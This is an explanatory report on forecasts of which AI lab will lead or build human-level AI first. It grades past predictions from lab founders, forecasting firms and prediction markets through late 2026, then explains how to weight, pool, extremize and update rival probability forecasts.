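*Metaculus Q4 AI benchmarking bots are closing the gap* reports that the best forecasting bot and a group of professional forecasters were both well calibrated in a tournament at the end of 2024. The professionals were still more accurate, because they gave higher probabilities to events that happened and lower ones to events that didn't.

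The scores differ most in how they penalize misplaced certainty. If someone gives an event a 0% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 2, but the logarithmic score is minus infinity, and the forecaster's average stays there however good their other forecasts are.

A forecaster's score also has to be compared with a baseline. Giving each of n options the same probability always produces a Brier score of 1 − 1/n and a logarithmic score of −ln(n). For six options these are 0.83 and −1.79, and a forecaster who can't beat them has provided no more useful information than a list of the labs.

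### One event, one score

The race to human-level AI will have only one winner under any given set of rules, so even the final result won't show who is good at predicting it. If Google wins after one forecaster gave it a 35% chance and another gave it 20%, that result was 1.75 times as likely under the first forecast, which is weak evidence that the first forecaster understood the race better. It would take roughly 40 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 40% predictions come true 40% of the time from one whose 40% predictions come true 25% of the time.

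Questions about announcements settle sooner. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance to a question by RyanBeck (2024), *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, and Metaculus resolved it as "no". The Information reported around the end of 2025 that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, two real-money prediction markets, put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026 at 11–15%. Such questions can be hard to judge. Greg Brockman, for example, has claimed that GPT-6 Astra might be AGI, but he was giving his personal view. Even a clear answer would be better evidence of how OpenAI describes its models than of which lab is ahead.

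### Musk and Altman on Google's lead

Some of the earliest dated forecasts about the race come from emails between OpenAI's founders, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In February 2016, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would likely pass 10% within two to three years, though perhaps not 50%. DeepMind had not built human-level AI by early 2019, which is consistent with a probability in that range.

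Elon Musk's best-known forecast was much bolder. In December 2018, ten months after leaving OpenAI, he gave it a 0% chance of being relevant beside Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". In the same email, quoted in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), he wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately".

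OpenAI did become relevant, but it also set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and raised $1 billion from Microsoft that year and far more later. Musk's forecast applied only if none of this happened. A fair scorer should therefore void it, as a bookmaker would, instead of giving it a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

Some of Musk's claims are easier to judge wrong. OpenAI's first $1 billion was well short of the billions a year he said it needed, yet in 2020 the company released GPT-3, which made it hard to call OpenAI irrelevant. In February 2018 Musk had also written that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", but OpenAI found another path through Microsoft. OpenAI says that when Musk left that month, he unconditionally put its chance of success at 0, but this is one side's account of a conversation, published during a lawsuit.

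On 1 October 2020, Sam Altman similarly wrote that OpenAI had no chance of matching DeepMind without "many billions of dollars", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). OpenAI got that money, so his claim also went untested.

Both men said that a challenger needed a great deal of money, which is weaker than saying that the richest lab will win. They also assumed that Google's lab was the leader that challengers had to catch. Google DeepMind has led the Epoch Capabilities Index only briefly, despite having the resources that worried them.

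### FutureSearch's pick for the end of 2026

In early 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch published a more detailed prediction, *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*. It ranks five labs on five factors, with 1 as the best, and predicts which lab would have the best AI systems at the end of the year. The last column of the table replaces FutureSearch's compute ranking with the order in Epoch AI's later estimates for December 2025.

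| Lab | Model quality | Data | Compute | Talent | R&D automation | Average | Average with Epoch AI's compute order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

Google had the best average across FutureSearch's five factors, but FutureSearch picked Anthropic because it thought talent and R&D automation mattered more than the other three. Anthropic beats Google only if each of those two factors is given at least 1.75 times the weight of each of the others. FutureSearch expected the race to depend on which lab built the strongest loop of AI speeding up AI research. It ranked Anthropic last on both data and compute but predicted that a lack of them would not slow the company down much.

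The compute ranking was the weakest part of the forecast. FutureSearch ranked xAI second and OpenAI fourth, while Epoch AI's estimates put xAI last of the five and OpenAI first. The rankings differ partly because FutureSearch marked OpenAI and Anthropic down for depending on other companies' hardware and gave xAI credit for chips it planned to add. With Epoch AI's order, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI tie on the average, so favoring Anthropic no longer means favoring a lab with a worse average.

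By late November 2026 the pick looked half right.

| Measure | Date | Leader | Anthropic's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 26 November | Anthropic and OpenAI, tied | Joint first |
| Artificial Analysis index | 17 November | Anthropic | First |
| GDPx | 26 November | OpenAI | Behind GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Arena, text | 16–22 November | Google | Claude Fable 5.2 seventh |

Parekh reports the tie on Epoch AI's index, and Artificial Analysis placed OpenAI second and Google third on its own index. GDPx is a new benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields where advanced AI could be most valuable, from chip design to law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but reports that it was poor at software engineering, the skill FutureSearch had based its argument for Anthropic on. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Google's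 Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 points on Arena and Fable 5.2 at 1,503, which means people would prefer Gemini's answer to Fable's about 53% of the time.

Which lab counts as leading depends on the date as much as on the measure. Google ranked first on both Artificial Analysis's index and Arena in the first week of November, according to *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and took first place on Artificial Analysis's index within days. FutureSearch promised to check its forecast at the end of 2026, so another release in December could change the result again.

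FutureSearch's forecast also didn't name a test. It predicted quality "broadly construed", which leaves room to choose a favourable ranking afterwards. Neither scoring rule applies, because the forecast gave no probability for Anthropic. FutureSearch deserves credit for choosing Anthropic when it was far from the obvious favourite on resources, but the forecast can't show whether 40% or 80% confidence would have been right.

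### Metaculus on who builds the first AGI

Metaculus does collect probabilities for the race itself, and the table shows how the crowd's forecast changed between November 2025 and the following summer.

| Date | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | Everyone else | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 35% | 21% | 18% | 26% | 61 |
| June 2026 | 33% | 22% | 26% | 19% | 78 |

Anthropic gained eight points, almost all of them from outside the top three. Forecasters seem to have become more confident that one of the established leaders would win, without losing much confidence in Alphabet or OpenAI. The group of forecasters also changed, so some of the shift may reflect new people rather than people changing their minds.

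Alphabet was the favourite in both months. Traders in two Manifold markets also favoured Google DeepMind to develop AGI first, according to The Information, and Geoffrey Hinton picked Google in December 2025. Yet by June Google DeepMind's best model was more than six months behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. The forecasts could still prove right, because the Metaculus community's median date for a general AI system was then December 2032, which would leave Google years to use its money and chips.

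That explanation has since become weaker. By October 2026 the median date on Metaculus had moved to November 2030, and an earlier date should favour the labs that are ahead now. That date comes from a separate question with its own definition. By then, 98 people had forecast the winner. The June split also predates GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, so it is a poor guide to what forecasters think in December.

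The crowd gave each of the three favourites more than a one-in-six chance in both months. If any of them wins, the crowd will have a better logarithmic score than an equal split over the question's six options, though that would be only one result.

### Markets on the best model

Short-range prediction markets have produced results. Most are bets on which company will have the top-ranked model on Arena on a given day, so they test predictions of popularity with voters as much as capability. The scores below group the options for the end of 2025 into OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and everyone else.

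| Forecast | Made | Winner and its probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, end of January 2025 | 3 January 2025 | Google, 83% | 0.05 | −0.19 |
| Manifold, end of 2025 | January 2025 | Google, 16% | 1.08 | −1.83 |
| Polymarket, end of 2025 | January 2025 | Google, 36% | 0.55 | −1.02 |
| Manifold, end of 2025 | April 2025 | Google, 34% | 0.54 | −1.08 |
| Manifold, end of 2025 | July 2025 | Google, 52% | 0.29 | −0.65 |
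| Manifold, end of 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | Google, 82% | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Good Judgment Open, ARC Prize 2025 | Final forecast | Another organisation, 28% | 0.65 | −1.27 |
| Polymarket, end of March 2026 | December 2025 | Probably Anthropic, at most 26% | At least 1.10 | −1.35 at best |
| Good Judgment Open, 13 November 2026 | January 2026 | Google, 41% | 0.44 | −0.89 |
| Equal split over six options | Any time | 17% | 0.83 | −1.79 |

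The Manifold figures come from one market, *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, on four dates. OpenAI led with 60% in January 2025, when the market had only 65 traders. Google then led with 34% in April, 52% in July and 82% in mid-December. The table counts Google as the winner because Google was first on Arena in mid-November and its Gemini was still the overwhelming favourite in January 2026 to top that month's rankings, according to odds displayed by Solflare, a crypto wallet.

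Manifold's January 2025 forecast did worse than an equal split on both scores. Polymarket traders, betting on nearly the same event at the same time, did much better. They gave Google a 36% chance and OpenAI 33%, according to odds quoted on the page of a rival question (Manifold, 2025), whereas Manifold's favourite was OpenAI.

The near-term forecast for January 2025 was easier. Mousterou (2025) recorded Polymarket's odds four weeks before the deadline, and a log of Arena's leaders in Manifold's *Until what date will an Google model hold the top position* shows Google in front until xAI's Grok-3 overtook it on 18 February. The final forecast for 14 November 2025 on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was even closer, but by then the answer was almost visible on the leaderboard. The crowd gave Google 93% and scored 0.01 (Good Judgment Open, *Which organization's large language model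 (LLM) will be ranked first*, 2024).

The ARC Prize result shows why it matters to score probabilities and not just favourites. On Good Judgment Open's question *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, forecasters gave OpenAI 29% and an organisation not on the list 28%. An unlisted organisation won, but the crowd's Brier score was still better (lower) than the 0.86 that an equal split over the seven options would have scored.

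Evidence against the forecasts for 2026 came sooner. *Prediction markets* (Kubinec, December 2025) reported that Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March and a 65% chance at the end of June. Stanford's figures for March ranked Anthropic first on Arena and Google third. If that order held to the end of the month, the 74% forecast had a worse Brier score than an equal split among the options, however Polymarket had divided the other 26%. Its logarithmic score was also worse, unless Polymarket had given Anthropic at least 17%. *Analysis of Google's Gemini API Updates and Market Implications* (Miller, 2026) reported that Google's chance for June was 30% in April, down from 65% but up from 18% a week earlier.

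Good Judgment Open's crowd was more cautious and did better. Its *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) shows that in January 2026 the crowd gave Google a 41% chance of ranking first on 13 November, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14% and Anthropic 13%. Google held the top two places in IT之家's ranking for that week. The forecast was right for that date, although Anthropic had led for part of the time between January and November.

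The three forecasts made ten to twelve months ahead have an average Brier score of 0.69, slightly better than the 0.83 for an equal split. This advantage rests on only two outcomes, both wins for Google. Similarly, the five forecasts for the end of 2025 all concern one event, so their results are not independent.

### What moved the odds

Traders often seem to have treated the latest release as a lasting change in the ranking. In Kalshi's market for the end of 2025, according to Kubinec, ChatGPT started as the clear favourite, xAI rose to 35% for two weeks around Grok-3's release, and Google climbed above 91% after Gemini 3. In January 2026, the odds on Solflare for the end of that year were 51% for Gemini and 24% for Grok. By July, xAI's chance had dropped to 3%, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*, and OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back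 Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026* described Polymarket traders as overwhelmingly favouring Anthropic. In October, Polymarket traders gave Google 70% and Anthropic 23% for the end of that month, according to 吳承岳's *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026).

Large swings in these markets can be reasonable. When the lead changes every few weeks, a new model alters each company's chances of being ahead on a date that is close. One trader on Manifold argued in 2025 that Google and OpenAI were level, so the winner would be whichever company released a model nearest to 31 December. If so, these markets partly measure launch schedules, which may be little help in predicting who reaches human-level AI first.

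Kubinec gives other reasons for caution about prediction markets. Polymarket and Kalshi attract many casual bettors. In December 2025, Polymarket traders put the chance that someone would buy Anthropic by the end of 2026 at 36%, but Anthropic went public instead. Traders with inside knowledge can make the odds more accurate, but mainly for things that insiders already know, such as a launch planned for next week. No employee knows which lab will reach human-level AI first, since that may be years away.

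Another Manifold market, *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, was closer to this report's question, but its test was vaguer because its creator was to decide the result by his own judgement of the models he could use. In April 2025 traders gave OpenAI 32%, Google 17% and Anthropic 14%. Their Brier score would be 0.54 if he chose OpenAI, 0.84 if Google and 0.90 if Anthropic, compared with 0.89 for an equal split over the nine options. Whether the traders look skilled therefore depends on one man's opinion, at a time when the leading models were very close.

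### Forecasts of AI dates

Researchers have studied when AI will reach a milestone more than who will get it there. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) examined decades of predictions and found that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and like those in earlier predictions that had already failed. Many people predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing.

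Large surveys have also been unstable. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined answer gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When the question was about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same achievement, the date was 2116, almost 70 years later.

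Panels have also underestimated progress on specific tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, gave a 2.3% chance. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Famous individuals have tended to err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked only the one about an Olympiad gold medal as correct. The four misses were Hinton's about radiologists, Dario Amodei's about AI writing 90% of code, Altman's about agents joining the workforce in 2025 and Musk's about AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most attention-getting claims, so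 one in five isn't an estimate of how often these people are right. But three of the four misses came from people who run AI labs, which is a reason to discount a lab leader's prediction of when his own lab will succeed.

*AGI Timelines (2026)* reports that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from 2060 in 2020 to 2031 in February 2026. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, since they could make that change now. The 29-year fall therefore suggests that Metaculus forecasters were slow to take in the evidence, though a few real surprises, such as ChatGPT, could also explain it. The median moved later again, to December 2032 in June, before falling to November 2030 by October.

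Whether a forecast came true can be as open to dispute as the forecast itself. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the 2024 predictions of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected leading AI to become a closely guarded national asset. The reviewer marks him down because capable AI has spread widely, but concedes that he was right on a narrower reading, since the most advanced models remain proprietary. Forecasts of the leading lab are similarly ambiguous, because a crowd can correctly predict which lab leads on Arena but not which leads on Epoch AI's index on the same day.

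## How to weigh rival forecasts against one another

When forecasts of the winning lab disagree, the weight you give each forecaster usually matters more than the formula you use to combine them. This procedure works for any set of forecasts about who will reach human-level AI first:

1. Check that all the forecasts answer the same question and sum to 100%. Otherwise you will be averaging probabilities of different events.
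2. Ask what each forecaster knows that others don't, and what they gain if people believe them.
3. Count forecasters who rely on the same data as partly one voice, because repeating a fact doesn't make it stronger.
4. Give more weight to people who have been accurate on similar questions, and pull overconfident forecasts towards a base rate.
5. Combine the forecasts with those weights.
6. When news arrives, adjust the result according to how much likelier the news was if the lab is going to be first.

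The examples below use three invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Lab A | Lab B | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| David | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Elena | 20% | 40% | 40% |

### Making the forecasts comparable

Two people can give different forecasts even if they agree about the labs. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds human-level AI by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance that lab A builds it first by then. She therefore gives lab A a 60% chance (0.30 / 0.50) of winning if the race ends by that date. David's forecast of 25% for lab A might cover races that last until 2050. Before averaging the two forecasts, a reader should ask both people to use the same deadline, definition of human-level AI and meaning of "first".

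The earlier example forecast of 45%, 40% and 35% for three labs adds up to 120%. Dividing each number by 1.2 fixes the total but leaves nothing for any other lab. It is better to set aside a share for the others first, say 20%, and split the remaining 80% in the same proportions, which gives about 30%, 27% and 23%.

A forecast without a number, such as Geoffrey Hinton's guess that Google will win, can't go into an average. His reasons are still useful, because a reader can check whether other forecasters have taken them into account.

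### What each forecaster knows and gains

A lab's staff can see its unreleased models, failed training runs and chip orders. That information is valuable, but they know much less about their rivals' private work. Lab leaders also gain investors, customers and recruits if people believe their lab will win, and investors and employees with shares gain if the share price rises.

A claim is weak evidence if the speaker would probably have made it even if it were false. Suppose a chief executive would say "we will be first" 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing the claim multiplies the odds that the lab will be first (the chance that it will be, divided by the chance that it won't) by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. This raises an estimate of 30% to only 34%.

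An admission that a rival is ahead is usually more informative, because it tends to go against the speaker's interests. Elon Musk made such an admission about Anthropic in 2026, but Anthropic rents many chips from his company, so he had some reason to praise it.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains how to discount an unreliable source without treating the doubt as evidence for the opposite. The analyst multiplies the source's numbers by its reliability and labels the rest as ignorance. For example, Clara works at lab A, owns shares in it, and forecasts a 60% chance that it will be first, with 20% for lab B and 20% for others. If we consider her 50% reliable, her forecast becomes 30% for lab A, 10% for lab B, 10% for others and 50% unknown. The discounted half doesn't go to lab B, because Clara's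 shares in lab A don't make lab B any better at building AI.

### Counting shared evidence once

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) uses an example to show why overlap in forecasters' evidence matters. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone picks one at random. Two forecasters each see a flip come up heads, and each correctly puts the chance of the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw separate flips of that coin, it is 4/5. The individual forecasts are identical in both cases, so we can't tell which combined forecast is right without knowing what evidence each forecaster used.

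Their model also contains a factor that works as a rough count of independent voices:

independent voices = n / (1 + (n − 1) × λ)

Here n is the number of forecasters and λ is the share of each forecaster's information that any other forecaster also has. If λ is 0.5, two forecasters count as 1.33 independent ones, and the 98 people who had forecast the first AGI developer on Metaculus by October 2026 would count as only about two. The true overlap is unknown, but most of those 98 can read the same compute estimates and benchmark results.

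Suppose David and Elena share half their information and Clara shares none of hers with them. David and Elena then get a weight of 0.67 each and Clara gets 1, which raises the average for lab A from 35% to 39%. If David and Elena relied on exactly the same data, they would get a combined weight of 1, and the average would be 41%.

### Using a track record

One way to reward accuracy is to use Bayes' rule and multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. In January 2025, Polymarket gave Google a 36% chance of having the top-ranked model at the end of the year, and Manifold gave it 16% on nearly the same question. Google won, so someone who had trusted both equally would now give Polymarket 69% of the weight and Manifold 31%.

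That is a large change to make after one event, especially one that depended on which chatbot voters preferred. A rough way to be more cautious is to take the square root of the ratio between the weights, which gives 60% and 40%. The evidence is thin for every forecaster, because very few forecasts made many months ahead about the leading lab have resolved, and no forecast about which lab will reach human-level AI first has resolved.

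A forecaster's accuracy on other subjects is an imperfect substitute for accuracy on AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay, says that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. A record on AI questions should therefore count for more than an equally good record on elections.

A record can also show how far to pull an overconfident forecast towards a base rate, which statisticians call shrinking:

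adjusted forecast = k × forecast + (1 − k) × base rate

Suppose the base rates are 30% for lab A, 30% for lab B and 40% for others, which is within the range that simple models of the race support. Clara has made 20 earlier forecasts of 60% on questions where the base rate was 30%, and nine of them (45%) came true. Her forecasts were 30 points above the base rate when they should have been 15 points above it, so k is 0.5. Applying k changes her forecast for the race to 45% for lab A, 25% for lab B and 30% for others, which lowers the equal-weight average for lab A from 35% to 30%.

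Twenty forecasts are too few to estimate k precisely. The standard error on Clara's 45% success rate is 11 points, so k could easily be 0.2 or 0.8. A reader who shrinks Clara's forecast to correct for overconfidence shouldn't also reduce her weight for it, since that would penalise her twice.

### Linear and logarithmic pools

Combining several people's probabilities into one is called pooling. The linear pool is a weighted average:

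P(lab) = w₁P₁(lab) + w₂P₂(lab) + … + wₙPₙ(lab)

Each P is one person's probability, and the weights w sum to 1. With equal weights, lab A's probability is (60% + 25% + 20%) / 3 = 35%.

The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities, using the weights as powers:

P(lab) = c × P₁(lab)^w₁ × P₂(lab)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(lab)^wₙ

The constant c makes the results sum to 100%. With equal weights, each outcome's figure before this correction is the cube root of the product of its three forecast probabilities. This is 0.311 for lab A, 0.304 for lab B and 0.317 for others. Dividing lab A's 0.311 by the total of 0.932 gives it a 33% probability.

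| Clara's weight | Linear pool, lab A | Logarithmic pool, lab A |
|---|---|---|
| Half the weight of each of the others | 30% | 29% |
| Equal | 35% | 33% |
| Twice the weight of each of the others | 41% | 40% |

Changing the formula moves the forecast for lab A by one or two points, while changing the weight we give Clara's forecast moves it by about eleven, so it makes sense to spend more effort on the weights than on the formula.

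The choice of pooling formula matters more when someone gives a probability close to zero. If one forecaster gives a newcomer a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, the linear pool gives 25.5% and the logarithmic pool about 9%. In a logarithmic pool, if anyone gives a lab 0%, its combined probability is 0%, whatever the others think.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains that, with three or more possible outcomes, the linear pool (a weighted average of the forecasts) is the only formula that keeps a forecast everyone agrees on and also makes the result for each event depend only on the probabilities people gave that event. This helps when websites list different rivals, because splitting "others" into Google, Meta and so on can't change lab A's total.

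The logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether forecasters update on shared news before or after pooling. Suppose news doubles each forecaster's odds on lab A. In the linear pool, lab A rises from 35% to 52% if we pool first, but to 49% if each forecaster updates first. The logarithmic pool gives 50% either way. Dietrich and List consider this a better reason for choosing a formula when the aim is accuracy, provided the forecasters have the same information.

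The linear pool is a reasonable default for our question because it is easier to check and doesn't let one forecaster's careless 0% rule out a lab. If the two formulas give very different results, the reader should find out which forecaster gave an extreme probability and why.

### When to make the average more extreme

If forecasters have separate evidence pointing the same way, their combined forecast should be more confident than any of their individual forecasts. Suppose Clara, David and Elena all start with equal probabilities for lab A, lab B and others. Each then learns something different and moves to 60% for lab A, 20% for lab B and 20% for others. Both the linear and logarithmic pools leave lab A at 60%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities here and rescaling, which gives 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.008 + 0.008), or 93%. If all three had only read the same report, the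 combined forecast should stay at 60%.

Real forecasters' evidence usually overlaps in part. Extremizing handles this by moving the average away from a starting probability:

extremized forecast = prior + d × (average − prior)

The prior is the probability before taking anyone's special information into account, and d is greater than 1. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) calculated which d gives the best guarantee when information is spread unfavourably among the forecasters. They assumed, roughly, that each additional forecaster's information adds less than the previous one's. Their d is about 1.4 for three forecasters and approaches √3, or about 1.73, for a large group.

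With three experts, trusting one at random guarantees at least 33% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the experts' information could achieve. Averaging their forecasts guarantees 52%, and extremizing the average guarantees 60%. These guarantees come from a theorem about estimating quantities such as economic growth, so applying them to probabilities is an extension.

With a prior of 30%, extremizing raises lab A's average from 35% to 37%, and the three options still sum to 100%. Older methods push probabilities away from 50%, which doesn't work here because all three averages are below 50% and would fall.

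Satopää and colleagues tested ways of pooling 44 superforecasters' predictions of 123 world events, using a Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The simple average scored 0.132, and an average of log-odds, which is close to the logarithmic pool, scored 0.128. Their own method, which estimates overlap and usually extremizes, scored 0.123. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.152. Most of the benefit came from using the forecasts, and the choice of formula added a little.

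Teams of superforecasters reportedly often need little or no extremizing (moving their average forecast closer to 0% or 100%), because the members have already shared what they know. Forecasters of the AI race mostly rely on the same public releases and estimates, so leaving their average alone is safer. Extremizing would make more sense for panelists from several labs who each had private evidence and hadn't yet shared it.

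### Updating on a new model or data centre

News should change a forecast by its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(news if the lab will be first) / P(news if it won't)

Suppose lab A has a 35% chance of being first, or odds of 0.54. It then releases a record-setting model. If labs that go on to win release such a model in 60% of quarters, and other labs do so in 40%, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 0.81, which raises lab A's chance to 45%.

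A quarter without a record-setting model from lab A is also evidence. The ratio is then 0.4 / 0.6, and the lab's chance falls to 26%. A forecaster who raises that chance after every success but never lowers it after a quarter without one will end up overconfident.

The opening of a new data centre often justifies only a small change in a forecast, because the lab may have announced it a year earlier. If a future winner has an 80% chance of opening it on time and any other lab has a 70% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1.14, and an on-time opening raises lab A's chance of winning from 35% to 38%. News that the lab has cancelled a data centre everyone expected could justify a larger change.

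Forecasters can easily count the same advantage several times. Lab A might raise money, order chips, open a data centre and release a model trained there. If each event has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and we treat them as independent, lab A's probability of being first rises from 35% to 53%. But once we know about the money, the later steps are less surprising, so their ratios should be closer to 1.

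### Questions that may never resolve cleanly

We may wait years to learn which lab reached human-level AI first, and judges may then disagree. Until then, a forecaster can state in advance how a near-term result would change her forecast. Suppose Elena thinks lab A has a 40% chance of holding the top score on Epoch AI's index at the end of June 2027. She gives lab A a 50% chance of reaching human-level AI first if it holds the top score then, and 20% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20%, or 32%. In July 2027 she should move to 50% or 20%, unless other news has changed her view, and if she doesn't, others can ask why.

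A proxy is good if those two conditional forecasts are very different. The top score on a single day is a weak proxy because the leader changes so often. Better proxies might be whether a lab keeps the record for seven months, or how much faster its research goes with AI help than its rivals' research.

Conditional forecasts can't show by themselves that one thing causes another. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of COVID-19 mask mandates. Governments may impose them because many people are dying, so a forecaster could link mandates with more deaths while believing that masks save lives. Similarly, a lab may build the biggest data centre because its models already sell well. A better way to learn what a forecaster thinks compute does is to ask how lab A's chance of reaching human-level AI first would change if it received a million more chips tomorrow,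 with everything else unchanged.

Nobody can check the answer to that question, so Karger and colleagues score people on how well they predict the answers of other careful forecasters. They divide forecasters with strong records into two teams, and each person predicts the other team's median. Someone who expects the other team to research the question thoroughly does best by doing the same. But if everyone expects low-effort answers, a low-effort answer also scores well, so the method needs some participants whom the others trust to make an effort.

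The evidence for reciprocal scoring is encouraging. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks. Participants scored on predicting other forecasters were slightly less accurate than those scored on real outcomes, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups were more accurate than people who received neither kind of score. However, according to the review, the set-up was closer to a related method than to full reciprocal scoring. In a separate study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to rank the effects of 13 US government policies on COVID-19 deaths.

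Reciprocal scoring handles private information poorly. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Large teams don't help with a lab's secrets, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding. An employee who knew such a secret would score better by ignoring it and predicting what outsiders think. Reciprocal scoring is therefore more useful for judging public evidence about the race than for revealing what labs know privately.

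### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-range questions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, humans took the top two places and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. The same AI was only 40th partway through the summer contest, so luck plays a large part. Astral Codex Ten concluded in July that the best human and AI forecasters were too close to tell apart. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026) reports that research had narrowed the gap with superforecasters without closing it, but the studies it cites for this are from 2025.

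These systems are also cheap. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's AI whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the AI gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources, for $8. Preseen's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right, and Astral Codex Ten doubts that success on short-range questions carries over to long-range, unusual ones. The race to human-level AI is unusual, but if it ends within a year or two, it will be closer to the questions people have tested these systems on.

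An AI forecaster may add little to forecasts a reader already has. *WorldCup Arena* (2026) asked AI models to predict matches at the 2026 football World Cup before they were played. The models picked the bookmakers' favourite in 86–90% of matches and were right 63.9% of the time, about the same as the betting market. If an AI forecaster looks up Metaculus and Polymarket before answering, someone who has already counted both should give its forecast little extra weight. Asking it not to consult markets or crowd forecasts would make its answer more independent.

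Many AI forecasters also run on models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which are all in the race. Their training could favour one company even if nobody intended it. Two simple checks are to put the same question to models from several labs, and to ask about every lab separately and see whether the probabilities sum to 100%.

### Are these probabilities too soft to use?

The case against using such numbers comes from a debate about a different question, the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of that risk. They say there is no good reference class of similar past events and no reliable theory from which to calculate the answer. They also doubt that a forecaster's skill carries over from other subjects. We wouldn't believe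 someone with an excellent record on elections who predicted that aliens would land within a year. Averaging the forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because most of the forecasters may share the same bias.

No past race closely resembles the AI race, models of how compute affects a lab's chances depend on guesses, and a whole crowd of forecasters can overreact to the latest release. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that published medians give people an easy number to copy, which would weaken reciprocal scoring here too.

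Some of their argument is weaker for this question. They show that a track record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates tiny risks, such as one in a million, but the main labs' chances are mostly between 5% and 50%, where errors show up much sooner. There are also partial reference classes, such as drug patent races and the record of which lab has led at each date. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe a long dispute over whether unique events can have probabilities. One reply is that every event is unique in some way, and that what counts as similar depends on the reference class we choose.

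Forecasts can also lose accuracy when they avoid numbers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) used 888,328 forecasts to test the criticism that precise probabilities in world politics are arbitrary. Rounding the forecasts into categories like those people express in words consistently made them less accurate. Those forecasts were about questions that resolved, so the result doesn't prove that the difference between 34% and 35% means anything in the AI race. But calling lab A "the favourite" could mean either 30% or 80%, which would justify very different decisions.

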